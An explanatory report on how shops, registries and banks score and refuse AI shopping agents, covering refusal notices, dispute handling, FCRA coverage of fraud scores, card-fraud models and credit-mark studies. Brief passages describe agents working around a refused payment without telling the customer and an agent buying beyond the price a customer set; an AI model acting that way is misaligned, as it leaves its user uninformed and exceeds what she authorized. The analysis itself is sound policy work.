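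| Interim access | Browsing at up to 10 page requests a minute; up to two tickets if the customer confirms the order herself |

The notice combines the duties in the two credit laws. A refused borrower may have to combine what the lender tells her with what the bureau has on file, but software can do this automatically. The registry would attach its reasons to each score, and the shop would add its own rule and forward both. If the shop refused the assistant only because of what happened during the current visit, the shop would leave the scorer's field empty, and the operator would know to complain to the shop.

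The reasons go further than Regulation B requires. "Excessive page requests" alone would resemble "length of residence", but the operator also sees the observed number and the limit, so it knows what to change. If the operator's engineers read the code automatically, or the assistant can adjust its own speed, the assistant might slow down before its next visit. This avoids some of the problems that Barocas and colleagues found, since page requests correspond directly to something the operator controls. Other problems remain, because an assistant that makes fewer requests may stay on the site longer, and a registry could score that too.

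The operator needs the full notice to repair the software, and the customer needs to know that she can still buy the tickets herself. Regulation B lets lenders send their notices through a third party, and a shop could likewise rely on the agent to inform the customer. But the operator may prefer its customers not to learn that shops distrust its product, and the agent could report only that the tickets were unavailable. The shop could give the customer a copy directly if she has an account. Otherwise it may be able to reach her only through the agent.

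If a network such as Cloudflare refuses the agent on the shop's behalf, the network would have to send the notice and keep a record of the refusal for the shop's staff.

A shop that turns away thousands of page requests an hour should not have to write a letter about each one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes plain-language reason letters for decisions with significant consequences, published general principles where individual explanations are not feasible, and a predictable way for people to have a decision reviewed. For agents, a shop could return the short code every time, send the operator one full notice per incident, and write to the customer only when she loses a purchase. Regulation B limits notices in a similar way. If a broker sends an application to several lenders and the applicant accepts one offer, the others do not have to notify her. Likewise, an agent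 that fails at nine shops and buys the headset at the tenth would not need to send its user nine explanations.

### Decisions made in seconds

A lender has 30 days to explain a decision partly because a clerk once had to read the file and type a letter. A registry that uses a simple model can calculate the reasons along with the score and supply them immediately. Explaining a complex model takes longer, but the shop could send the decision first and the reasons a few minutes later.

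Correcting a mistake is slower. If a registry took the 45 days that a credit bureau may take, the concert would probably be over before the operator had an answer. Even the one day in the model notice is too long for a popular show that sells out in ten minutes, so interim access matters more for agents than for borrowers. The shop can let the customer confirm a small order on her own phone before the dispute is settled. This takes an honest buyer a few seconds and prevents a reseller from buying two hundred tickets unattended.

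This will not suit every refusal. If the registry suspects that someone is using a stolen card, letting the order go through during the investigation could allow the fraud to succeed. The shop could instead hold the tickets for a few minutes while the bank checks with the cardholder. An agent suspected of copying a catalog could be given a slower connection in the interim. An honest price-comparison agent could manage with that, but copying the whole catalog would take much longer.

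### Attackers who learn from the reasons

The model notice reveals the limit on page requests to a scraper. This does little harm, because the scraper could find the limit in a few tries and the shop wants it to stay within the limit.

Telling an impostor what gave it away, such as overly regular pauses between clicks, is more dangerous. Regulation B would not let a lender withhold a main factor because of that danger, but a registry could reasonably do so. It could report that it could not confirm the agent's identity and ask for a signed request, which the real operator could supply immediately.

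Some honest agents do not sign their requests, so they would get a vague reason and no quick remedy. The registry could show the full evidence in their cases to an independent reviewer, much as European companies must show their trade secrets to an authority or a court when a customer demands an explanation.

The evidence field creates a more awkward conflict. If an attacker made 150 visits and the notice lists 90, the attacker learns that 60 went undetected and can study what they had in common. But an honest operator needs such a list to discover, for example, that 30 of the visits came from someone else's agent. The registry could mostly avoid this conflict by putting only signed visits in an operator's file, since neither an honest operator nor an attacker would learn much from a list of visits it had signed itself. It should probably do this anyway, given how often behavioral fingerprints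 point to the wrong agent.

### Disputes by the thousand

An agent that can make purchases can also file disputes, and its operator can run thousands of copies. The rise in credit complaints gives some idea of how many disputes might follow, although most of those complaints still had a person behind them.

To protect consumers from slow bureaus, the rule requires a bureau to delete any disputed entry it cannot verify in time. Operators of AI agents could easily abuse the same rule. Suppose a registry can investigate 1,000 disputes a day, and a dishonest operator files 100,000 at once. After 30 days the registry would have investigated 30,000 and would have to delete the other 70,000 entries, including the accurate ones.

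The registry could reject disputes that look alike, as some credit bureaus' software does, but an agent can write each one differently, and honest disputes may also look alike. If a faulty monitor at one shop wrongly flags 5,000 visits, the operator will have 5,000 valid and nearly identical complaints. It would be better to let the operator file them as one dispute. A limit on the number of disputes should apply to each verified operator, since a limit on each agent would only encourage the operator to create more agents. The registry could also charge a deposit and return it when the dispute succeeds, though even a refundable deposit is a burden for a small operator with many wrong entries.

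Much of the checking could be automatic. An operator would have to submit its logs with the dispute, and software would compare them with the shop's. A person would review only the cases where the logs conflict. This requires some protection against forged logs from either side. If the agent's signatures cover the time and address of each request, the shop can prove that it received forty signed requests in a minute, but it cannot invent requests that the agent never signed.

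The registry could then keep a disputed entry that the shop had supported with signed requests until someone showed that the entry was wrong, and delete an unsupported entry if nobody verified it by the deadline. An operator that flooded the registry with disputes could still get entries removed, but only unsupported ones.

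## Check approval and return scores: which fraud scores the law covers

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the rights to see and dispute a file apply only to "consumer reports". Credit reports clearly qualify, but only some fraud scores have been treated as such. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied the act to companies that advise shops whether to accept a check, but in 2022 a federal judge refused to apply it to a company that advises shops whether to accept a return.

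### Refused checks

A shop that takes a check hands over the goods before it knows whether the bank will pay. Check approval companies use records they keep on consumers to tell the shop, on the spot, whether to accept the check. In April 2013 one of these companies, Certegy, rejected a Maine woman's check at a large grocery chain, although she had plenty of money in her account, according to Bangor Daily News' *Certegy settlement a warning for credit reporting industry* (2013).

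That August, Certegy agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle the FTC's charges that it had violated the act. The FTC alleged that Certegy tracked disputes so poorly that it was late in deleting wrong information, according to Hunton's *FTC Announces 3.5 Million Dollar Settlement in FCRA Case*. The complaint also accused the company of trying "to shift the burden of conducting a reinvestigation to consumers", as quoted in Ad Law Access' *FTC Settles FCRA Charges Against Certegy for $3.5 Million* (2013).

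TeleCheck, a competitor, agreed to pay the same amount in January 2014. The FTC alleged that TeleCheck refused to investigate some disputes, was slow to correct errors and lacked reasonable procedures for keeping its information accurate. It also accused TeleCheck's debt-collection affiliate, which supplied some of that information, of breaking the rules for furnishers. The penalty matched the second largest the FTC had ever obtained under the act.

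Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. But the FTC treated TeleCheck as a consumer reporting agency, the act's term for a bureau, and Troutman's *FTC Penalizes Check Authorization Provider and Associated Collection Agency $3.5 Million* explains that TeleCheck's recommendations to shops were consumer reports. A shopper whose check was refused therefore had much the same rights as a refused borrower, at least in law.

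### Refused returns

Retailers also lose money to fraudulent returns. When a shopper returns something, a store can ask a company called The Retail Equation for a risk score and refuse the return if the score is bad. In 2020 Shadi Hayden sued the company, and the case grew to include other shoppers and seven retailers, among them Sephora, CVS and Home Depot. The shoppers alleged that the scores drew on their purchases, their driver's license details, people who seemed to be related to them, and other customers who were in the store with them. They also alleged that The Retail Equation would not disclose their scores or correct its data.

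In May 2022, Judge David Carter of the US District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the shoppers' claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2022). Credit, under the act, means a right to pay later, and the stores were not offering one because they already had the shoppers' money. The shoppers argued that the store was instead the debtor when it owed a customer a refund. Carter replied that the score would then not concern the consumer's eligibility for credit, and that a store cannot be a consumer. One retailer's contract described The Retail Equation as a "consumer reporting agency" that produced "consumer reports", but he gave this label no weight.

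I find the ruling less convincing on the act's other purposes. The definition of a consumer report also covers eligibility for any purpose that the act authorizes elsewhere, including a legitimate business need in connection with a "business transaction that is initiated by the consumer". A customer who returns a sweater has arguably initiated such a transaction. Carter quoted this part of the definition but explained only why no credit was involved. Another judge could decide differently, since a district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

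Carter also dismissed a claim under California's consumer privacy law. The law lets people sue when poor security exposes their data, but these stores had shared the data on purpose. Law360's *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* reported at the time that only a claim for invasion of privacy went forward. Carter allowed it partly because shoppers were allegedly scored on people they might not have chosen to associate with. Other shoppers brought a similar class action against the company, *Hannum et al. v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al*.

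### Scores that shoppers did not know about

A shopper knows when a store has refused her return, but customers of Airbnb and OkCupid had less reason to suspect that a company called Sift was helping to judge whether they could be trusted. Sift's system tracked 16,000 factors. In 2019, a Wall Street Journal columnist wrote that Sift had no file under a person's name that it could produce on request.

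Sift began supplying files that summer. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill asked for hers and received more than 400 pages, according to an excerpt from her article quoted in Boing Boing's *New York Times writer is shocked* (2019). The file contained every message she had sent to Airbnb hosts and years of food deliveries. Another excerpt, in beSpacific's *I Got Access to My Secret Consumer Score*, mentions an order of chicken tikka masala and a record of each time she had opened a cryptocurrency trading app. Such a file shows a customer how much the company knows about her, but she could hardly tell from it which of 16,000 factors might get her blocked. Access was also unreliable at first. A HuffPost reporter who followed Hill's instructions that November had still not obtained her scores when she wrote about the attempt.

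In June 2019 a California consumer group had asked the FTC to investigate such scores. The complaint, #REPRESENT's *Secret Surveillance Scoring* (2019), accused companies of using them to charge some customers more, give them worse service or refuse their returns. It pointed out that people could not correct errors in scores they had never heard of. It also exaggerated in places, for example by suggesting that data brokers had enough information to predict everyone's behavior with nearly 100 percent accuracy.

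The group relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can use section 5 against a company whose scores fall outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but it does not give a shopper the right to see her file or have her dispute investigated. The FTC can also ignore a request like this one, and its investigations are usually confidential. #REPRESENT complained that the agency had held a seminar on these scores in 2014 and then done nothing.

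### The test for a consumer report

A score has to meet three conditions before the Fair Credit Reporting Act treats it as a consumer report.

The first concerns who compiles it. A consumer reporting agency is a company that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply reports to others. The act exempts a report that covers only the reporting company's own dealings with the consumer, so a shop can tell another shop that a customer's check bounced without becoming a consumer reporting agency.

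The source and purpose of the information can matter too. In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), job applicants objected to a LinkedIn service that helped employers find an applicant's former colleagues. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case, partly because LinkedIn's members had supplied their job histories in order to share them. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, a Minnesota judge let a similar claim proceed in 2021 against MyLife, a website whose profile of a job seeker stated that he had "Court or Arrest Records".

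The second condition is that the information bears on a consumer's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. This is broad enough to cover almost any score of a person's conduct. However, the act defines a consumer as an individual, so a score of a company does not qualify.

The third condition is that someone uses or collects the information, or expects to use it, as a factor in deciding whether the consumer is eligible for personal credit or insurance, for employment, or for another purpose that the act authorizes. Return scores failed this condition. Check approval more plausibly meets it, because a shop that accepts a check trusts the customer to pay, much as a lender does.

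### Eightfold's hiring scores

A pending case may clarify the first condition. On January 20, 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, whose software assesses applicants for large employers. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), they allege that Eightfold secretly collected data such as social media profiles, locations and device activity, and used it to score each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly gave people labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

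If the allegations are true, the second and third conditions look easy to meet, since the labels describe personal characteristics and employers use the scores in hiring. Eightfold mainly disputes the first condition. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarizes a brief in which Eightfold describes itself as a software company that does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports. On this view, the employer is using a tool to read the job applications it receives, as it might use a spreadsheet.

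The applicants can answer that the act covers companies that evaluate information as well as those that assemble it. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the more a tool goes beyond organizing facts such as job titles and generates its own judgments of a person, the stronger the case for calling the result a consumer report. But if judging people were enough, the act might cover any program that ranks résumés, even one an employer runs on its own computers. The applicants have a stronger case if they can prove that Eightfold gathered data from elsewhere.

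The case moved from a California state court to federal court. On August 4, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case around the beginning of September. If she denies the motion, Eightfold could still win the case later. In 2024, the CFPB issued guidance stating that the act covers algorithmic hiring scores, as the applicants argue, but it rescinded the guidance in 2025.

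### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates credit from fraud more explicitly. Its Annex III classifies systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but it exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. An amendment postponed the start of these duties to December 2, 2027.

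Fraud detection needs more secrecy than credit scoring, but that doesn't make a wrong refusal less harmful to the customer. The exemption also covers the whole system, including parts that need no secrecy.

An agent registry might not need the exemption, because a score that predicts whether an agent will overload a website does not measure anyone's creditworthiness and so would fall outside this entry in the list. The General Data Protection Regulation does not exempt fraud scores, so the EU court's ruling against SCHUFA could still help a customer whom a shop refused because of a fraud score.

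### Is an agent's score a consumer report?

Whether US law covers a score depends partly on whom the score describes. Suppose a registry keeps one score for a shopping assistant that a software company offers to 10,000 customers. The company is not an individual, so it has no right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to see or dispute the score. The score also reveals little about any one customer, even though it may prevent her from buying something.

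The answer is less clear if the registry scores each customer's copy of the agent separately and links it to her verified identity, as Experian's binding of people to agents might allow. The copy's record would then be largely a record of her shopping. If she told it to buy two hundred tickets and it tried, a low score would reflect on her character or reputation. A registry could reply that it measures how software behaves. If a fault in the copy's harness made it reload a page forty times a minute, the customer would get the same low score however honest she was. Both arguments may be right, since the same file could contain both kinds of entry.

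A registry that collects records from many sources and sells scores to many shops would probably meet the law's condition about who compiles the scores. It could not easily use Eightfold's defense, because no single shop supplies all the data. A shop that keeps its own log of agents' visits would be exempt. Experian is already a consumer reporting agency for its credit reports, but that doesn't settle whether the law covers its other products, because the same company can sell products that are not consumer reports.

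The hardest condition to apply is the one about how the score is used. When an agent buys a headset with a card, the shop extends no credit to the customer, so the reasoning about returns would exclude the score from the law. But the customer has initiated a business transaction, and the shop has consulted an outside company's file before accepting it, as with a check, which supports covering the score. The registry could argue that she remains eligible to buy the headset because the shop has refused only her software and she can place the order herself. That argument is good if the shop's website is open to her, but poor if she relies on the agent because of a disability or if the shop sells only through agents.

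An agent's score could also affect credit at the checkout. If the customer's agent chooses to pay in installments and the lender checks the agent's score before agreeing, the score helps decide whether the customer gets credit. The table gives the likely result for each use, but the law is unsettled.

| Score | Decision | Is it a consumer report? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's own log of an agent's visits | Whether to admit the agent | No, if it covers only the shop's own dealings |
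| A registry's shared score for a company's product | Whether to admit the agent | Probably not, since it describes no individual |
| A registry's score for one customer's copy | Whether to accept a card purchase | Unsettled |
| A registry's score for one customer's copy | Whether to grant her an installment plan | Probably, if the score reflects on her |

A registry could try to stay outside the act by including a clause in its contracts that forbids lenders to use its scores. The clause would be some evidence of how the registry expected its customers to use them. But if calling a product a consumer report in a contract does not make it one, disclaiming that label should not be enough to avoid the act, particularly if the registry knows that lenders are using the scores.

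The CFPB could clarify the question with a rule, but in May 2025 it withdrew its proposals on data brokers, which would have treated many more companies as consumer reporting agencies (Hudson Cook, 2026).

Keeping a separate record for each customer would stop resellers from lowering the scores of honest customers who use the same assistant, but those records would look more like consumer reports. A registry that wants to avoid the act's duties therefore has a reason to keep one shared score, even if it knows separate scores would be more accurate.

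## Card-fraud scoring and the cost of wrong refusals

When the law gives a refused customer no way to dispute a score, the company has to find its own mistakes. Banks that score card payments usually find out about the frauds they let through, because cardholders complain, but they are much worse at finding the honest payments they refuse.

### A running profile for every card

Horan (2014) recalls in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* that criminals were increasingly paying with counterfeit cards in the early 1990s. A bank could close an account when a customer reported her card lost, but a customer whose card had been copied still had it and might notice nothing until the bill came. Banks also used simple rules, such as flagging an account that made more than a set number of payments in a day, but these missed a lot of fraud and flagged many honest customers.

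HNC Software introduced a system called Falcon in September 1992. Strickland (1993), in *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*, reproduces a press release explaining that Falcon compared each payment with the cardholder's own buying patterns and with recent trends in fraud. In HNC's patent, Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, in *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, describe how such a system works. It keeps a profile of each customer, made up of moving averages that cover about six months. At each monthly update the latest month gets a weight of one sixth:

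new average = 5/6 × old average + 1/6 × latest month

If a customer who averages $600 a month spends $1,200 in December, her new average is $700. If her profile were only one month old, the latest month would get a weight of one half, and her average would rise to $900. One unusual month therefore changes a new customer's profile much more than a long-standing customer's.

When a cardholder makes a payment, the system feeds the amount, the time and the type of shop, along with her profile and her past week of payments, into a neural network, a statistical model that learns to separate past frauds from honest payments by adjusting its internal weights. Unlike a simple scorecard, the network can flag a large late-night payment even if large payments and late-night payments are each normal for her.

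The network produces a fraud score, with reason codes for the bank's analysts. If the score arrives before the bank authorizes the payment, the bank can approve a low score, decline a high one, and check with the customer about a score in between, for example by calling her. HNC also designed a slower version that scored the day's payments in the evening, so it could only stop a thief's later purchases.

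The card networks also added their own scores. In 1993 Visa and HNC agreed to build a system that would score every payment request passing through Visa's network for signs of fraud at the merchant, and HNC planned to feed that score into Falcon.

### What happened to fraud losses

Fraud cost about 18 cents per $100 of US credit card payments in 1992 and 5.2 cents in 2012, according to FICO's *Infographic*. Falcon spread widely during those years, and American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported around the time of version 4.0 that 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it. FICO, which later bought Falcon's maker, HNC, believes Falcon played a key role but says card security features and more careful customers also helped. Nobody compared similar banks with and without Falcon over those twenty years, so its share of the improvement is unknown. The 1992 figure is also uncertain, since Machine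 Learning Times puts fraud that year at almost 1 percent of card transactions.

Falling losses also do not show how many honest payments the banks refused. A bank could cut its fraud losses to zero by refusing every payment.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a bank scores 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its system catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the honest payments. That sounds accurate, but 1 percent of 999,000 is 9,990, so the system flags 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments:

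share of flags that are right = 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8 percent

How often the system's flags are right depends heavily on how common fraud is. In a 2026 Merchant Risk Council survey cited by Visa, merchants reported that an average of 3.5 percent of their orders were fraudulent. At that rate, about 77 percent of the same system's flags would be right.

The bank can also move the cutoff. The figures in this table are invented, apart from the "middle" row, which repeats the example.

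| Cutoff | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| High | 700 | 1,998 | 26% |
| Middle | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Low | 950 | 29,970 | 3% |

Each lower score threshold catches fewer additional frauds and flags many more honest customers. Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 200 more frauds and flags about 8,000 more honest payments, or 40 for each additional fraud stopped. Lowering it again flags about 400 more honest payments for each additional fraud stopped.

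The best cutoff depends on whose losses count. Suppose the bank declines every flagged payment, loses $200 on each fraud it misses, and loses $2 in fees on each honest payment it declines. Lowering the cutoff from high to middle saves the bank $40,000 in fraud and costs it $16,000 in fees. Lowering it again, from middle to low, would save only $10,000 and cost $40,000, so the bank chooses the middle cutoff.

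Now suppose each wrong refusal also costs the shop and the customer $18 between them. Moving the cutoff from high to middle then costs them about $144,000, none of which appears in the bank's accounts. If the bank had to pay the whole $20 for each wrong refusal, it would keep the high cutoff and decline about 8,000 fewer honest payments. Competition corrects this a little, since a customer whose card keeps failing will switch to another bank's card.

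A challenge does less harm than a refusal if the customer can answer it quickly. But investigators can make only a limited number of calls, and they may start to ignore alerts if most are false.

### Learning from the payments it flagged

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a fraud system modeled on the one their industrial partner uses every day. Fixed rules first block requests that look clearly fraudulent. The system authorizes the rest, and then hand-written scoring rules and a statistical model rate each payment's fraud risk. Investigators call the cardholders behind the riskiest payments and record whether each payment was legitimate. The model retrains on these answers, usually at the end of the day.

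The bank learns different things, at different times, about different payments:

| What happened to the payment | What the bank learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator checked it | Whether it was honest | Soon after the alert |
| It went through and the cardholder disputed it | That it was probably fraudulent | Often weeks later |
| It went through and nobody disputed it | Nothing, but the system counts it as honest | After about a month |
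| A rule blocked it | Usually nothing | Perhaps never |

The prompt answers therefore come from a skewed sample. Fraud may make up a quarter of the payments that investigators check but only a thousandth of all payments, so a model trained only on their answers would learn too little about ordinary customers. It would also learn little about new types of fraud that its current version rates as safe, because investigators would rarely check those payments. The older answers cover far more payments, but they reflect last month's fraud. They also contain mistakes, since a small theft that the cardholder never notices is recorded as an honest payment.

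Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested a way to use both sources on more than 75 million online card payments made over three years. They trained one classifier on the investigators' recent answers and another on the older ones, then combined their predictions. If they had trained one model on everything together, the much more numerous old answers could have outweighed the recent ones. They measured how many frauds the combined classifiers found within the limited number of alerts that investigators could check, and found the strategy particularly effective.

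The method makes better use of what the bank knows, but payments blocked by the rules never enter the database the model learns from. Investigators remove rules that cause too many false alerts, but they have to notice the false alerts first.

A bank could fill the gap by letting a small random share of flagged payments through. At the middle cutoff, letting through one flagged payment in a hundred would release about 109, of which about 9 would be frauds. The bank would lose about $1,800, at $200 per fraud, to learn what happens to the other 100. That seems a good price for testing a rule, although the bank would have to explain to about nine customers why it let a suspicious payment through.

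### How many honest payments do shops and banks refuse?

In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, 65 percent of merchants reported wrongly challenging or declining between 2 and 10 percent of legitimate customers. This figure is a rough indication at best. Two Visa companies that sell services to merchants commissioned the survey, and the figure counts requests for an extra code together with refused sales. It also relies on estimates by merchants, who cannot count mistakes they never discover.

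When a card payment is wrongly declined, the shop loses a sale and perhaps a regular customer, the customer has to find another way to pay, and the bank loses a fee. Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants with disputed payments, points out in Financial IT that a false decline produces no chargeback. A missed fraud, however, produces a dispute with a date and an amount. A fraud manager who lowers the cutoff can therefore show how much money this saved, but much of what it cost goes unrecorded.

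### An honest agent looks like a thief

A shopping agent may visit thirty shops in a minute and buy at three in the morning because the price has just dropped. The fraud-prevention company Signifyd explains that the agent's payment may also come from a data center far from the customer's home, without the usual browsing trail. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give an example of a rule that assigns a fraud score of 0.95 to a card used on two continents within an hour. If a customer buys lunch in Lyon and her agent, running on a server in Virginia, orders a headset ten minutes later, that rule could treat her as a fraud victim.

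FICO, which sells Falcon, acknowledges much of this in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce*. Speed used to be a sign of fraud because people cannot make hundreds of payments in seconds, but an authorized agent can. No baseline exists yet for normal agent behavior, and the data used to train today's models contain no agents. FICO promotes a newer model that learns each party's own pattern of activity, so it does not need a general baseline for agents. This applies Falcon's original idea to agents. It should help with an agent that shops every week, but it will help less with one that is new or whose behavior changes with every errand.

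Some of the old assumptions also appear in a scoring scheme designed for agents. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 100 that limits how much an agent may spend. An agent loses points for making more than ten payments in a minute, paying outside its usual hours, or spending more than five times its average. The scheme does allow for variety, since it records payments to a new shop only for information.

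The rule against "probing" is harsher. An agent with a score between 40 and 59 may spend up to $100 at a time. If it makes three payments of more than $85 within an hour, the scheme blocks it immediately and takes off 15 points. An agent that bought three $90 presents for a customer in that time would trigger the rule. It would then need 30 successful payments, at half a point each, to regain those points. The rule would catch some thieves who stay just under a limit, but honest people also buy several things at similar prices, especially in December.

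### How banks and shops treat agents

Some banks refuse customers' agents outright instead of scoring them. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). Royal Bank of Canada announced a similar block that month, citing fraud risks (PYMNTS, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*, 2026).

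JPMorgan also refuses card payments when a customer has given an agent her card number, while agents are using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup (PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026)). An honest customer's agent may therefore succeed or fail depending on which bank issued the card.

The payments company Stripe offers a way around this. For Muse, Meta's personal agent, Stripe can issue a virtual card that works only once, for the purchase the customer approved, so a thief who stole the number afterwards couldn't use it. But merchants complain that these count as commercial cards, which cost them more to accept.

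Card networks prefer to admit registered agents. According to Birch (2026) in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact. Fortune (2026) reports that American Express has promised to protect customers from mistaken purchases by agents registered with it. Registration makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but a rule that refuses every unregistered agent will refuse even those that behave honestly.

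Merchants seem divided over whether to trust AI agents. The fraud-prevention company Ravelin reports that 53 percent of online merchants trust AI agents more than human shoppers, while 47 percent trust humans more. Merchants who say in a survey that they trust agents may still run software that blocks them.

### Is agent traffic riskier?

Most of the published figures measure the risk of people who click on a chatbot's link and make the purchase themselves, rather than the risk of agents. Ionescu (2025) reports that Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, found that visitors from chatbots were 2.3 times riskier than visitors from Google search at a large ticket seller, and 1.8 times riskier at an electronics seller. Deloitte gives a figure of 110 to 170 percent riskier than human traffic for the third quarter of 2025, but it too concerns merchants with many orders that came through chatbots.

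Visa saw malicious payments by bots rise by 25 percent in six months, and by 40 percent in the United States. That shows criminals are automating more of their work, but because the figures cover only malicious bots, we can't tell from them how often a payment by a customer's own agent is fraudulent.

Even if agents were as risky as in Riskified's worst figure, refusing all their payments would mostly block honest ones. Suppose agents make 20,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 payments, and 0.23 percent of the agent payments are fraudulent, compared with 0.1 percent of the rest. A complete ban would stop 46 frauds and refuse 19,954 honest payments, or more than 400 for each fraud. That ratio is about as bad as the one for the last step down in the cutoff table.

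Banks have other reasons for a ban. An agent that holds a customer's password can do much more damage than one that holds a single-use card number, and banks may also worry about paying for an agent's mistakes. These are good reasons to control what an agent can reach, and JPMorgan does support sharing account data through approved services. But they are weaker reasons to refuse a small purchase the customer has approved.

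A bank that refuses every agent also gets no examples of honest agents for its fraud model. Meanwhile, its competitors will find out which agents cause disputes.

### Who reports a wrongly blocked agent?

A shopper whose card is refused at the till knows immediately and can call her bank. If an agent is buying her a headset and the payment is refused, it may use another card or another shop and tell her only that the headset has arrived. She has no reason to complain, so neither the bank nor the first shop learns that it refused an honest payment. Complaints will become rarer as agents get better at working around refusals.

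Asking the customer to confirm a payment also works less well when her agent is the one paying. If the agent tries to pay at three in the morning, she probably won't answer the bank's text message until she wakes up, and by then the offer may have expired. The bank would record a suspicious payment that nobody confirmed.

The operator is in the best position to notice wrong refusals. If a company's assistant makes 50,000 purchases a day and one bank suddenly starts declining a third of them, the operator can easily see the pattern, even if no single customer cares. But the operator also wants its agent to succeed and might call every refusal a mistake. The bank could check by asking a random sample of the affected cardholders whether they had wanted the purchase, as investigators already do with flagged payments. These questions could wait until morning, since the bank would use the answers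 to correct the model, not to save the sale.

The cardholder's answer may be harder to interpret than it used to be, because a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorized. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a conference discussion of this problem. If a customer asked for a headset under $200 and the agent bought one for $300, she may well tell the bank that she did not approve the payment. If the bank then records the payment as fraud, even though no thief was involved, its model will learn to treat similar agents' payments as fraud.

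Banks need a separate label for an agent's mistakes. American Express may have an advantage here, because its promise to cover agents' mistaken purchases gives customers no reason to report a mistake as a theft.

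## Bad marks and missing histories: feedback loops in credit

A bank that refuses a payment rarely learns whether the payment was fraudulent. A credit score can also distort the evidence by helping to cause the default it predicts. If a lender charges a borrower more because her score is low, the larger payments make her more likely to fall behind, and if she defaults, the score seems to have been right. Researchers cannot tell from ordinary credit files how often this happens, because people with low scores usually have other troubles that could also lead to default.

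Laws that limit how long a bureau may report a bad mark provide a better test. In the United States, a bureau must remove a bankruptcy after ten years and most other bad marks after seven. The borrower is the same person the day after the deletion, but lenders see a cleaner file. If her life then improves in ways that the lives of similar people with visible marks do not, the mark was probably holding her back.

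### Deleted bankruptcies in the United States

Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed 44,353 people whose Experian files in July 1994 showed a past bankruptcy, and 20,000 whose files did not. Deleting the bankruptcy record helped most when the rest of the file was good. People who had scored just below the middle of the population despite their bankruptcy moved ahead of another 19 percent of consumers, and their card limits rose by about $1,800. Deletion changed almost nothing for people with the lowest scores.

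The higher scores lasted less than a year. By September 1997 the people who had lost their marks owed about $8,200 more than their original scores and debts predicted, and more of them were behind on payments. Musto concluded that lenders had lost useful information and lent too much. This suggests that the mark had been preventing some of the defaults it predicted, rather than causing them, by keeping people out of debts they could not repay.

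*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) had a better comparison group. Americans can file for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, which cancels most debts at once, or Chapter 13, which requires them to repay part over several years. Credit bureaus delete Chapter 13 bankruptcies from people's records after seven years and Chapter 7 bankruptcies after ten. Chapter 7 filers still have the bankruptcy on their records at seven years, so they show what would have happened to Chapter 13 filers without the deletion.

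Deleting the bad mark raised the average credit score by 9 points, from 594, in the files of about 300,000 people. Three years later, their card limits were $1,328 higher, an increase of about half, and their card balances were $781 higher. But Dobbie and colleagues found little change in employment in the tax records of 3.5 million people, and could rule out a gain of more than 0.4 percentage points.

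They also found no sign of the later harm that Musto reported. Their result probably deserves more weight, because he measured that harm by comparison with people who had never gone bankrupt.

To find out why employment barely changed, Dobbie and colleagues tested whether a deleted bankruptcy still predicted anything. Among people with similar earlier scores, those with a deleted bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years. The rate among people who had never filed was 19.3 percent. But the deleted bankruptcy was almost useless for predicting whether someone would keep a job, so employers lost little by ignoring it.

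### Missed payments and jobs in Sweden

In Sweden a missed payment stays on file for three years. Until October 2003 the registries deleted these marks only at the end of the calendar year. They then began deleting each mark exactly three years after recording it. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 kept the mark until the rule changed, which was three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted a year later kept it for only three years. The change made little or no difference to people who defaulted late in the year, so *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) uses them for comparison.

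They studied pawnshop borrowers, many of whom had little steady work. In the published version (2018), they estimate that one more year with a bad credit mark lowered employment by 3 percentage points and yearly wages by $1,000. Credit fell by only a quarter as much.

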